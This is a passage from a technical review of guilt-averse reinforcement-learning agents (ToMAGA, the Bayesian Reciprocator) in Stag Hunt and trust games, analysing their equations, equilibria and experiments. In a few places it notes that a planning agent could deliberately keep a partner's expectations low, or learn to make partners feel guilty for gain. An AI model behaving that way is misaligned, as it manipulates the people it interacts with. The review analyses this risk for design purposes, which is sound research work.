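The "guilt" in this model is not a response to letting someone down. The utility function is

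*U* = own payoff − α × max{0, own payoff − partner's payoff}

which penalises being ahead of the partner and contains no expectation. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, a later paper that uses the same function, makes this explicit: *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* explains that at α = 1 a player gets no benefit from having more than the partner.

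Suppose the investor sends all 20 units, so that the trustee holds 60. Returning one unit costs the trustee 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so returning money pays if α is above one half, and it pays until both have 30. (This fits a remark by Hula and colleagues that players with α above 0.5 behave much like those with α = 1.) A trustee with simple guilt and a sensitivity of 1.5 would behave differently:

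| Investor expects back | Trustee with α = 1 returns | Trustee with simple guilt (θ = 1.5) returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |

Estimates of "guilt" from this family of models are therefore estimates of inequity aversion, and a designer shouldn't use them to set an agent's sensitivity to guilt. Converting the model to one of guilt would be fairly easy, though, because a level-1 trustee already models what the investor has inferred, and so what the investor expects back. The designer would only have to replace the gap between the payoffs with the amount by which the trustee's return falls short of that expectation.

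Planning could make the converted agent worse in one respect, because simple guilt rewards an agent for keeping its partner's expectations low. An agent that looks seven rounds ahead can do this deliberately, by returning little at first so that its partner expects little later. In this game, the investor would probably respond by sending less, which limits the temptation, but there is no such limit when the partner can't withdraw.

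### Cooperation without a guilt term

The agent of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which infers whether its partner is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself, has no guilt term at all. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility with one partner is

*U* = own payoff + *B* × partner's payoff

where *B* is its current belief that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. With several partners, it adds one such term for each.

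In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, giving costs 1 and brings the other player 3, so Bob gives whenever *B* is above one third. *B* starts at one half, so he is willing to give. If Alice keeps her money on the first move, *B* falls to about 0.02 and he stops giving, but if she keeps it in response to his own refusal, *B* is about 0.66 and he is still willing to give. To tell these cases apart, Bob has to consider what Alice believed about him when she acted. An agent without beliefs about the other player's beliefs would treat justified retaliation as selfishness, and cooperation could collapse after a single mistake.

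Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy the types that earn most. Costs, benefits and the number of options changed with every interaction, so a fixed rule such as "copy the partner's last move" couldn't apply. Selfish players prevailed when pairs met only once or twice. When pairs met three or more times, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type, and with nine meetings it stayed the most common until about 30% of actions were mistakes. It also did better than a type that tries to keep its payoffs level with its partner's.

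When players met only once but everyone could watch, the Reciprocator still prevailed, even when more than 20% of actions were mistaken. It tolerated errors in perception much less well, and selfish players took over when these reached 7.5%. The agent assumes that everyone who watched an event saw the same thing, so when observers see different things, players form different opinions of each other without realising it.

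Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested the Reciprocator in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against well-known fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The fixed strategies failed to sustain cooperation once the error rate passed 10%, while the Reciprocator sustained it at two to three times that rate. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the partner's beliefs can support cooperation without guilt. The experiment didn't include a guilt-averse agent, so it doesn't show that guilt would do worse.

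The two mechanisms fail in different situations. A Reciprocator wouldn't tip a taxi driver, whatever the driver expects, because each dollar costs it 1 and the driver's gain is worth at most 1 to it. But it stops caring about a partner who exploits it, while an agent with simple guilt still feels guilty about disappointing a defector who expects cooperation. A designer could combine the two by multiplying the guilt sensitivity by *B*, so that the agent feels guilty only toward partners who would mind disappointing it.

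The number of belief sets that the Reciprocator has to store depends on which players see each event. If every action is either public or private to a pair, the number grows in proportion to the number of players. If different groups see different events, the Reciprocator may need one set for each possible group, which is 1,024 for ten players and over a million for twenty.

### What extra depth gains in competition

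De Weerd and colleagues measured the value of depth by letting agents play against opponents exactly one order below them. They used four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

- rock-paper-scissors
- a version with five moves, each beaten by one other
- a version with five moves, each beaten by two others
- Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins the round

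They varied both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1. Average scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither side has an advantage.

| Game | First order against zero | Second against first | Third against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | ahead if its learning speed is above 0.1 | ahead, by slightly less | small lead, above 0.5 only if the opponent never learns |
| Five moves, each beaten by one | ahead, by slightly less than with three moves | ahead, by slightly less than with three moves | small lead |
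| Five moves, each beaten by two | ahead in most cases | reliably ahead only if its learning speed is above 0.7 | ahead of slow learners, poor against fast ones |
| Limited Bidding | ahead if its learning speed is above 0.08 | ahead if its learning speed is above 0.12; scores 0.13 lower on average | almost level, above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |

Fourth-order agents gained almost nothing over third-order ones, and in most of the games the faster learner won. The third order adds little because when a second-order opponent meets a deeper agent, all its predictions fail. It loses confidence in them and falls back on simple play, then recovers, and these constant changes make it hard to predict.

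These results are only indirectly relevant to guilt. In competition, a belief about the opponent's beliefs is useful only if it improves a prediction, and de Weerd and colleagues found that in rock-paper-scissors a longer memory of the opponent's moves helped more than modelling the opponent's mind. A guilt-averse agent needs the first-order belief even if it doesn't help predict anything, because the guilt penalty depends on that belief.

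### Mismatched depths in cooperation

Cooperating agents can fail because they reason to incompatible depths. Mu and colleagues paired agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with a reasoning depth, or order, of 0, 1 or 2. In their simplest task, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and each earn 5 points whenever their choices differ, for a maximum of 75 points each. The other tasks were two grid games, in which the agents had to get past each other, and a cooking game in a shared kitchen. The table gives the range of averages over 30 runs per pair.

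| Task | Orders differ by one | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, remembering the last round (points) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, remembering how often the partner chose each (points) | 75 | 0–22 |
| First grid (steps, at most 30) | about 6 | 23–30 |
| Second grid (steps, at most 30) | 7–8 | 30 |
| Cooking (steps, at most 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

The game starts with both agents on the same option. An order-0 agent that remembers only the last round switches to the option its partner didn't choose. An order-1 agent expects that switch, so it stays. Pairing an order-0 agent with an order-1 agent therefore gives a perfect score. Two order-0 agents keep switching together forever, and two order-1 agents both stay, each waiting for the other to move.

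An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, just as an order-0 agent does. A pair therefore does well in this game when one agent's order is odd and the other's is even. By the same reasoning, an order-3 agent should do well with an order-0 partner, although their orders differ by three. Mu and colleagues tested no agents above order 2, so their data fit both this explanation and the general claim that orders should differ by one.

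The advantage also shrank with a third option and more random answers from the models. Pairs whose orders differed by one then averaged 47 to 74 points, while the other pairs averaged 35 to 66. Both changes were made at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

Their remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's order while playing. It keeps three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and each predicts the real partner's next action. The agent chooses one of these predictions, responds to it, and then records which of the three were wrong. Mu and colleagues tried two rules for choosing:

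- **Follow-the-Leader** uses the imaginary partner with the fewest errors so far.
- **Hedge** gives each a weight, multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after every error, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. If orders 0 and 2 have each been wrong once and order 1 never, order 1 has a 58% chance of being picked.

With partners of fixed order, both rules scored between 70 and 75 in the A-or-B game. When the agent met a copy of itself, Follow-the-Leader scored 0 and Hedge scored 64 to 68. Two copies using Follow-the-Leader observe the same failures and switch at the same time, while Hedge's randomness lets the copies act differently. Guilt-averse agents trained in identical pairs could have the same problem.

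In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler estimate but report no experiments. The agent starts with two numbers, *a* and *b*, whose ratio is its first guess at the partner's average level. After *m* rounds, the estimate is (*a* + sum of the levels observed) ÷ (*b* + *m*). If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the first guess is 1.5, and seeing levels 0, 1 and 1 lowers it to 1. The formula works only if the agent can tell the partner's level from the partner's play, which the A-or-B game shows may be impossible. The agent must also solve a number of planning problems proportional to its own level, and in one of the paper's two versions it must solve them again after every update.

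The Stag Hunt rewards agents for doing the same thing, so mismatched orders are less dangerous there. Many partners may not reason about others at all, and deeper reasoning would be wasted on them. When Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent cooked with a partner trained by reinforcement learning, it mostly classed that partner as order 0.

### How much depth guilt needs

*Theory of Mind*, a 2014 paper on how such reasoning may have evolved, points out that players need beliefs about beliefs only if each can affect the other. This holds for selfish players, but simple guilt requires one level of belief about belief even where selfish reasoning requires none. The taxi passenger, for example, still needs to know what the driver expects, even though he can do nothing more to her.

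One level is also usually enough. If the agent has a history with its partner, or the partner has honestly stated what it expects, the agent can calculate how much it would let the partner down without modelling what the partner thinks the agent believes. In that case, it is more useful to improve the estimate of the partner's expectation, for instance by estimating how quickly the partner learns, than to add a second level.

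A second level becomes useful when the partner may be guilt averse too. To predict such a partner, the agent must estimate what the partner thinks the agent expects of them. According to De Weerd and colleagues, an agent's second-order beliefs come to resemble its zero-order beliefs when both players see every move, so the agent can use *p* for both. Doing so could avoid ToMAGA's mistake of predicting that a guilt-averse partner will act selfishly.

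The agent also needs more than one level when its partner knows that it is guilt averse and can exploit this. In the trust game of Nihonsugi and colleagues, a player B with a sensitivity of 0.5 cooperates only if player A puts the chance of cooperation above 93%. A player A who believes the chance is 60% can state 95% and receive 780 yen instead of 220. To detect this, B has to consider how A expects B to interpret the statement. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling A that B would see the figure, but an agent in regular use can't count on its partner not knowing this.

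Some uncertainty remains however deeply B models A. If B's sensitivity is 1 and both players know it, B will cooperate with an A who is certain of cooperation, and would defect against an A who is certain of defection. Both sets of beliefs are consistent, and B can't work out which one A holds by reasoning further. B needs evidence, such as a promise, a custom or the fact that A went in.

Guilt from blame formally requires a third-order belief, but the same shortcut applies when everything is public, because third-order beliefs then resemble first-order ones. The shortcut fails when the partner can't see what the agent did or knew, as with the hidden theft or the roll of the die. The agent then needs the extra levels of belief to keep track of what its partner could have observed.

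## Turning the beliefs into a penalty that shapes learning

ToMAGA turns its two beliefs into a number that affects what it learns, using three equations that Nguyen and colleagues based on simple guilt. As before, *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner hunts stag, *q* is its estimate of the chance the partner assigns to the agent hunting stag, and θ is its guilt sensitivity.

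The agent begins with the payoff that it thinks its partner expected. It multiplies the partner's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

expected payoff = 40*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 30(1 − *p*)*q* + 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

It then compares this figure with what the partner actually got:

penalty = θ × max{0, expected payoff − partner's actual payoff}

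Finally, it subtracts the penalty from its own payoff:

shaped reward = own payoff − penalty

### The training loop

The agent learns from the shaped reward in a loop, which it repeats for each episode:

1. It acts until the episode ends and records what happened.
2. It learns whether each policy was cooperative and updates *p* and *q*.
3. It calculates the penalty and the shaped reward.
4. It uses the shaped reward to adjust its value function, which guides its next choices.

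In the one-shot game, the agent keeps one value for hunting stag and one for hunting hare. After each round, it adjusts the value of the action it took:

new value = old value + step size × (shaped reward + discount × best average payoff next round − old value)

The best average payoff next round is the most the agent could earn on average if its partner behaved as *p* predicts. This payoff leaves out guilt, but the omission hardly matters because the agent adds the same amount whichever action it took.

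Nguyen and colleagues don't give the step size or the discount, so suppose they are 0.1 and 0.9 and that the values of hare and stag both start at 0. If both hunters take hares and both beliefs are 0.5 after the update, the shaped reward is −480 at the experiments' sensitivity of 200. The best average payoff next round is 25, from hunting hare. The value of hare therefore drops from 0 to about −46 in a single round, and the agent will prefer stag, whose value is still 0.

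For the grid, two neural networks replace the list of values. One estimates future reward and the other chooses moves. The agent trains both with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method that improves a policy in small steps. The agent receives the penalty only at the end of an episode, so it has to learn over many episodes which moves led to the penalty.

The order of the steps affects the size of the penalty. Battigalli and Dufwenberg measure disappointment against what the partner expected before play, but ToMAGA updates its beliefs before it computes the penalty, so its own bad behaviour has already lowered its estimate of what the partner expected. In the earlier example of a 30-round partnership, one hare hunt reduced *q* to about 0.04. The agent would then think that its abandoned partner had expected a payoff of about 1.5, when the true figure was close to 40. Computing the penalty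 from a copy of the beliefs saved before the episode would fix this.

### The Stag Hunt at a sensitivity of 200

A sensitivity of 200 is about 250 times the highest average in the human samples described earlier. This table shows the agent's shaped reward when both beliefs are 0.5 and when both are 0.2. The agent thinks the partner expects 22.5 in the first case and 19.2 in the second.

| Outcome | Reward without guilt | Both beliefs 0.5 | Both beliefs 0.2 |
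|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent hunts stag, partner hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent hunts hare, partner stag | 30 | −4,470 | −3,810 |
| Both hunt hare | 20 | −480 | 20 |

With beliefs of 0.5, the agent thinks that mutual hare hunting gives its partner 2.5 less than the partner expected. This adds a guilt penalty of 500, so the agent would rather hunt stag alone and get nothing. With beliefs of 0.2, it thinks the partner expected less than the 20 they received, so it feels no guilt, and hare is again the best reply to hare.

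If the two beliefs are equal, the expected payoff rises above 20 once they exceed one third. The agent prefers hunting stag alone to sharing in mutual hare hunting only when the penalty exceeds 20, which at a sensitivity of 200 happens when both beliefs reach about 0.34. A small increase in the beliefs therefore takes the agent from no guilt to enough guilt to change its preference.

Agents with low beliefs may still learn to cooperate if their partners experiment. With both beliefs at 0.2, the penalty for abandoning a stag-hunting partner is so large that hunting stag is better on average if the partner hunts stag in more than about one round in 200. Agents that are still learning usually try each action more often than that. So agents can get stuck in the way the table's last column shows, but one this sensitive to guilt could easily escape early in training.

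### Taking account of what the partner did

The first equation treats the partner as if they didn't know their own choice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg instead calculate the expectation from the partner's strategy. With their method, as in the earlier calculation, an agent that hunts hare lets a hare-hunting partner down by 10*q* and a stag-hunting partner by 40*q*.

| Both beliefs | Outcome | Let-down in ToMAGA | Let-down given the partner's move |
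|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both hunt hare | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | agent hunts hare, partner stag | 22.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | both hunt hare | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | agent hunts hare, partner stag | 19.2 | 8 |

Under this version, guilt about mutual hare hunting starts as soon as *q* is above zero. At a sensitivity of 200, the guilt outweighs the payoff of 20 from hunting hare once *q* exceeds 0.01, whereas in ToMAGA both beliefs must exceed about 0.34.

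ToMAGA's version also has the strange side effect that the agent's guilt about mutual hare hunting disappears as it becomes more convinced that its partner is cooperative. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and both hunters take hares. The agent incurs a guilt penalty if *p* is 0, because it believes its partner expected 25, but not if *p* is 1, because it then believes its partner expected 20.

ToMAGA's formula does make sense if a learning program chooses its moves at random, with probabilities set by its policy. Before choosing, the program would expect the average over both moves. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, likewise treat a player's plan as a set of probabilities and distinguish it from what the player then does. In their trust game, A can stay out and get 1, or go in and get 2 if B shares and 0 if B takes everything. If A is certain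 to go in and believes B will share with probability 0.8, A expects 1.6. If A's probability of going in is only 0.5, that expectation falls to 1.3, and A is less disappointed when B takes everything.

The two formulas give the same average penalty for hunting hare whenever the expected payoff in ToMAGA is above 20 and the partner behaves as *p* predicts. With both beliefs at 0.5, the average let-down is 12.5 under both formulas, so the earlier threshold of 0.4 still applies. But ToMAGA has already learned the partner's label when it calculates guilt, so it could set *p* to 1 or 0 accordingly, without extra computation, if the designer wanted guilt to depend on what this partner hoped for at the start.

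### When cooperation is the only equilibrium

Nguyen and colleagues use the shaped rewards to show that guilt can remove the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare. Here *F* is the payoff that the agent thinks its partner expects, which we treat as fixed. For stag to be the only equilibrium choice, it must be the agent's best reply whether the partner hunts stag or hare.

If the partner hunts stag, the agent gets 40 by hunting stag too and has no guilt, because the partner can't have expected more than 40. Hunting hare gets it at most 30, so stag is always better.

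If the partner hunts hare, there are three cases:

- When *F* is 20 or less, neither action causes guilt. Hare brings 20 and stag brings 0, so the agent hunts hare.
- When *F* is between 20 and 30, hunting hare brings 20 − θ(*F* − 20), while hunting stag still brings 0. Stag is better if θ is above 20/(*F* − 20).
- When *F* is above 30, even hunting stag leaves the partner somewhat disappointed, with the 30 they get from a hare. The difference in let-down between the two actions is then always 10, so stag is better if θ is above 2.

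For general payoffs, let *m* be what each hunter gets when both hunt hare, *g* what a lone stag hunter gets, and *c* what a hare hunter gets when the other hunts stag. If *F* is above *m*, the condition is

θ > (*m* − *g*) / (min{*F*, *c*} − *m*)

When this holds for both hunters, mutual stag hunting is the only remaining equilibrium.

With the main payoffs, no sensitivity below 2 satisfies the condition, however much the partner expects. Average human sensitivities of 0.3 to 0.8 may be enough to make someone hunt stag when the partner might do the same, but not to remove the bad equilibrium. With the tournament payoffs (5, 4, 2 and 1), the minimum sensitivity is only 0.5.

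Nguyen and colleagues add that more sensitive agents have a better chance of reaching the good equilibrium. Their proof shows that the range of expectations that satisfy the condition widens as θ rises. It doesn't show that learning will bring the agents into that range, and the benefit of raising θ soon levels off:

| Guilt sensitivity | Payoff the partner must expect | Belief needed in ToMAGA (*p* and *q* equal) | *q* needed given that the partner hunts hare |
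|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 25 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 8 | above 22.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | above 21 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 200 | above 20.1 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

In ToMAGA, the required belief never drops below one third, however sensitive the agent is to guilt, because below that level guilt is zero and multiplying it by a higher sensitivity still gives no penalty.

The condition also requires the agent to prefer hunting stag even when it is certain that its partner is hunting hare, in which case the agent gets nothing and its partner gets 30 instead of 20. This does no harm if the partner then notices that it would get 40 by joining the stag hunt. But if the partner keeps hunting hare out of habit, the agent keeps getting nothing.

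### Why correct beliefs bring mutual defection back

Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved a result, Observation 2, that seems to contradict this one. In any game where players move simultaneously and chance plays no part, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium after the players become guilt averse, no matter how sensitive to guilt they are. In the Stag Hunt, mutual hare hunting is therefore still an equilibrium even at a sensitivity of 200.

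The proof relies on players having correct beliefs in equilibrium. Each player therefore expects exactly the payoff they receive, so nobody is let down. Switching to another action can't earn a player more, because the players were already in equilibrium in the original game, and it can't reduce their guilt, because they had none, so nobody has a reason to switch. For example, if two hunters both expect hares, each expects 20 and gets 20, so neither feels guilty.

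Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues hold the partner's expectation fixed while they look for an equilibrium. If it is fixed at 22.5, mutual hare hunting disappoints the partner and can't be an equilibrium. But a partner who knew that both were going to hunt hare wouldn't expect 22.5. In an equilibrium with correct beliefs, the expectation falls to exactly 20, and the condition fails because it requires more than 20.

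The condition therefore describes a temporary pressure on agents that still expect more than mutual hare hunting can give them. This pressure can help during learning, because a program that has already moved to stag hunting will probably stay there, where no agent gets less than it expects. But the condition does not guarantee that the agents will end up cooperating.

Observation 2 doesn't always hold when players take turns. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Ann can end the game at once, which gives Bob $2. If she doesn't, Bob can stop or continue, and if he continues, Ann can share the money or grab it. A selfish Ann would grab, so Bob would stop, and Ann therefore ends the game at once. But if her sensitivity to guilt is above 1.5 and she knows that Bob expected $2 from the start, she would share, because grabbing would let him down by the full $2. Bob can foresee this and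 would continue, which gives Ann a reason not to end the game and removes the bad equilibrium.

The grid version of the Stag Hunt also has several steps, so Observation 2 doesn't cover it. But the example depends on Ann having a way to leave Bob with less than he would get in the bad equilibrium. On the grid, if both hunters go for the hares and catch them as expected, neither is disappointed, so the bad outcome is probably still an equilibrium.

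Guilt can do more to create good equilibria than to remove bad ones. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's Observation 3, if the players in a game without chance are sensitive enough to guilt, any efficient outcome is the certain result of some equilibrium. An outcome is efficient here if every other outcome leaves at least one player with less.

In the trust game of Nihonsugi and colleagues, the efficient outcome is that A goes in and B cooperates. By the earlier calculation, a guilt sensitivity above about 0.46 is enough to support this outcome if A is certain that B will cooperate. Guilt makes the outcome possible, since a selfish B would never cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, mutual stag hunting is already an equilibrium for selfish players. The only problem is reaching it, and Observation 3 does not help with that.

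### Low expectations that confirm themselves

The traditional equilibrium assumes that players' beliefs are correct, an assumption that Battigalli and colleagues consider very questionable. For players who meet repeatedly and learn, they recommend the self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about things the player never sees.

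A partner's expectation is one of these things. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks that its partner expects nothing of it. It hunts hares without guilt, and its partner soon responds by hunting hares too. The agent can't tell from the payoffs that its partner once expected more, and by now the partner may no longer do so.

ToMAGA is especially prone to this because it estimates *q* from its own past moves. Each hare it takes lowers *q*, which reduces the penalty for the next one. Suppose both beliefs start at 0.5 and lose a tenth of their value after every round of mutual hare hunting. At a sensitivity of 200, the penalties in the first three rounds are about 315, 174 and 68, and there is no penalty from the fourth round on.

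If the agent took the partner's move into account, the penalty would start at 900 and stay large enough to make stag the better reply for 37 rounds. This would give the agent much more time to change its behaviour, but the penalty would still run out eventually, as Observation 2 implies.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the agents' starting beliefs and how fast they learn. An agent that begins at 0.5 and responds strongly to the first penalty may switch to stag before its guilt fades. One that begins at 0.2 gets no penalty for mutual hare hunting and depends on its partner occasionally trying the stag. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that expectations that start at or below the payoff from mutual hare hunting must first rise during training. A designer could start the agents with high beliefs, but this assumes part of the cooperation that the guilt is supposed to produce.

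The trust game has a similar trap. Attanasi and colleagues model players who don't know each other's guilt sensitivity, and show that an equilibrium without trust always exists. If no A ever goes in, a B who sees A go in can take it for a mistake by someone who expected nothing back, and keep the money without guilt. Every A expects this and stays out. The equilibrium depends on B finding that explanation plausible, and fails if a B who is sensitive enough to guilt infers instead that A went in expecting B to share.

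### Partners who exploit guilt

Guilt-averse agents can also be manipulated, since a partner can get more from them by seeming to expect more. ToMAGA has some protection because it ignores anything its partner tells it. An agent that learned about expectations from messages would lose this protection. That might not matter much in the Stag Hunt, where a partner who convinces the agent to hunt stag by claiming to expect it gets 40 by hunting stag too, but only 30 by taking a hare. In the trust game, the lie benefits only the liar, as in the earlier example of the player who falsely states a belief of 95%.

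To find out whether people use such opportunities, Cardella (2015), in *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*, ran an experiment with 444 students in Arizona. Player A could stay out, which gave A $6 and B $2, or go in and let B choose between two options:

- "Right" gave A $10 and B $4.
- "Left" gave B $6, and gave A either nothing or $6, with equal odds.

After going in, most As learned whether they would get zero or $6 if B chose left. They could only show B the true amount or say nothing. An A who wanted to make B feel guilty would reveal a zero and hide a $6. In a second version, A had no chance to stay out, so B had no trust to repay. Bs behaved similarly in both versions, so Cardella combined the data.

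| What B saw | Bs who chose right |
|---|---|
| A would get nothing from left | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| No information | 7 of 61 (11%) |
| A would get $6 from left | 2 of 33 (6%) |

Making the harm visible clearly worked, but the As hardly used it strategically. Of those who learned that the amount was zero, 70% revealed it, compared with 60% of those who learned it was $6. The difference isn't statistically significant.

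The payoffs explain part of this. At the rates in the table, an A who would get nothing from left earned about $4.00 on average by revealing that and $1.15 by staying silent. An A who would get $6 earned about $6.24 by revealing it and $6.46 by hiding it. Hiding good news therefore gained only about 20 cents, and people may well have preferred to be honest. The 30% who didn't reveal the zero gave up much more. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they didn't think revealing it would make B feel much guiltier, though Cardella also considers the possibility that some people feel guilty about making others feel guilty.

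The experiment is better evidence that people respond to visible harm than that they respond to expectations. In the message, A told B how little A would get, but not what A had expected. Simple guilt predicts the observed pattern because, for the same expectation, a lower payoff is a bigger let-down. But Cardella points out that a B who wanted to help whoever was worst off, or to increase the total payoff, would also choose right more often. A common form of inequity aversion doesn't explain the result, because choosing right always left B with $6 less than A.

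Designers can't assume that a learning program will be as restrained as human players. If a program earns more by making its partner feel guilty, it will probably learn to do so by trial and error unless someone builds in a constraint against it.

A guilt-averse player can be exploited even without any message. Attanasi and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which each player gets 1 if A stays out. If A goes in, B can share, which gives each player 2, or keep everything, which gives B 4 and A nothing. Suppose that A can feel guilty too, and that B plans to keep everything and believes there is a 50% chance that A will go in. B then expects 2.5 on average. If A stays out, B gets 1, which is 1.5 less than expected.

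Going in costs A only 1, so an A with a sensitivity above two-thirds goes in and gives B the whole 4, knowing that B will return nothing. Attanasi and colleagues show that there can be an equilibrium in which every B keeps the money and every guilt-prone A goes in. As in the lone stag hunt for the sake of a hare hunter, the cause is that simple guilt gives a selfish partner's hopes as much weight as anyone else's.

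### Not knowing whether the partner feels guilt

ToMAGA doesn't know whether its partner is guilt averse. Both players in the trust game just described face a similar uncertainty. If both know that only B can feel guilt, B sees A go in and has to estimate how likely A thought B was to share. B shares when θ multiplied by this estimate exceeds 1. A doesn't know θ and goes in only if sharing seems at least 50% likely. B can work this out, so B's estimate is at least 50%. B will therefore share if θ is above 2 and keep the money if θ is below 1.

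When B's sensitivity is between 1 and 2, B's choice depends on how confident B thinks A was that B would share. If B's sensitivity is 1.3 and B puts A's confidence at 0.7, their product is 0.91 and B keeps the money. If both players knew B's sensitivity, they could settle on an equilibrium in which A is certain that B will share, which would raise the product to 1.3 and lead B to share. B can therefore be trustworthy with a partner who knows B's sensitivity and untrustworthy with one who doesn't.

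If A might also be guilt averse, A's choice to go in is harder to interpret, because A may have gone in to avoid disappointing B, without expecting anything in return. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why many Bs in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment thought A expected less than a selfish A would need to expect to go in. In a group of guilt-averse agents, one agent's cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of what it expects from the others.

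Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, tested the effect of revealing B's type with 320 students in Milan. They asked each B to imagine having taken all €4 and say how much they would give back to A for each of eleven possible levels of A's expectation. In half of the sessions, A then saw their partner's answers before playing, and both players knew this.

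Guilt was the stronger motive in the answers of 88 of the 160 Bs, who mostly offered to pay back more when A had expected more. Stringhi found only one guilt-averse B out of 64 at the same university, but sorted people by their choices in a game with real money, whereas these answers were hypothetical. Asking about eleven expectations in a row may also encourage people to vary their answers.

The answers still helped to predict behaviour, as Bs who expressed more guilt were more likely to share, whether or not A had seen their answers. Showing the answers to A pushed pairs towards the extremes, with more trust and sharing when B seemed very prone to guilt. Without disclosure, more players held intermediate beliefs. The theory predicts this pattern if guilt depends on expectations. If B cared only about how the money was divided, A's knowledge wouldn't change B's choice.

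A designer could make this kind of disclosure easy for artificial agents by publishing each agent's guilt sensitivity, θ. Agents that could check each other's θ would find it easier to settle on cooperation. But a selfish partner could also use θ to work out how much disappointment to fake, so an agent that reveals its sensitivity also needs a way to check what its partner claims to expect.

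## Testing whether the agent is guilt averse and whether it helps

A guilt penalty can make an agent cooperate more without making it respond to anyone's expectations. In the Stag Hunt, a large enough fine for hunting hares would do the same. Testing an agent with a guilt penalty therefore involves finding out whether it does better than agents without guilt and whether its choices depend on what its partner expects. Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested whether it does better, using the one-shot Stag Hunt, a tournament, a small grid and the larger Island game.

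### The one-shot game

Pairs of agents played the one-shot game for 500 steps with the main payoffs (40, 30, 20 and 0) and a guilt sensitivity of 200. Some pairs were ToMAGA agents. The others, which Nguyen and colleagues call guilt-averse agents without theory of mind, had the same guilt penalty but never updated their first-order belief. The researchers varied how likely each player was to hunt stag at the start and measured how likely the first player was to do so at the end.

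The ToMAGA pairs cooperated more, most clearly when both players started with a low probability of hunting stag. The results are in two heat maps, with no averages, so it is hard to say how large the difference was. The comparison also included no selfish learners, so it doesn't show what the guilt penalty itself contributed.

The name "without theory of mind" is misleading, because these agents still use a first-order belief to calculate guilt. They never update this belief from its initial value. That value matters a great deal, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it.

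Suppose the belief is fixed at 0.5 and both hunters keep taking hares. The agent predicts this correctly, so its estimate of the chance that its partner will hunt stag falls towards zero. By ToMAGA's formula, it then thinks its partner expected 25. The partner gets 20, so the agent incurs a penalty of 1,000 every round. ToMAGA's penalty shrinks over time, because each hare it takes lowers its first-order belief. By the published equations, the agent with the fixed belief should therefore have the stronger reason to switch to stag, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

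A belief fixed at zero would fit the result better, since the agent would then feel no guilt when both players hunt hares. The programs may also have differed from the equations. Either way, the experiment compares an updated belief with a fixed belief whose value is unknown, which is a much narrower test than comparing agents with and without theory of mind.

### The tournament

In the tournament, Nguyen and colleagues matched the members of a group at random in each round and had each pair play the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1. After 5,000 rounds, they averaged the group's common reward over the last 100. They compared four kinds of group:

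- only ToMAGA agents
- only Pavlov agents
- one ToMAGA agent among Pavlov agents
- only agents with theory of mind but no guilt

A Pavlov agent hunts stag with a probability that rises after a round when both players acted the same way and falls after a round when they acted differently.

The ToMAGA groups earned more than the Pavlov groups, and a single ToMAGA agent raised the common reward in small groups. In larger groups, the agents without guilt converged much more slowly than ToMAGA, so they had earned less by the end. This comparison is useful evidence about guilt because the agents without guilt kept the beliefs but not the penalty. However, they might have caught up in a longer tournament.

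Pavlov agents are odd opponents for a test of cooperation because a reliable partner can make them less cooperative. Suppose one currently hunts stag 20% of the time and its partner always does. They do the same thing in only one round in five, so the Pavlov agent's probability of hunting stag falls four times as often as it rises. Beating a group of such agents doesn't show that ToMAGA would do well against a partner that learns from its own rewards.

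### The grid

On the 4 × 4 grid, two agents can chase a moving stag or walk to stationary hares. They catch the stag only by reaching its square together. Nguyen and colleagues compared selfish learners, inequity-averse agents, guilt-averse agents with a fixed first-order belief, and ToMAGA. The agents started near either the stag or the hares.

| Agent | Started near the stag | Started near the hares |
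|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | didn't learn to cooperate | learned to take hares very early |
| Inequity averse | cooperated | cooperated, but learned more slowly than both guilt-averse agents |
| Guilt averse, fixed belief | cooperated about as well | learned faster than the inequity-averse agent |
| ToMAGA | cooperated about as well | learned fastest |

All three agents with a social motive learned to cooperate from both starting points. They performed similarly when they started near the stag, but learned at different speeds when they started near the hares. Learning faster is a smaller advantage than learning something the others can't, though it could matter where training is expensive.

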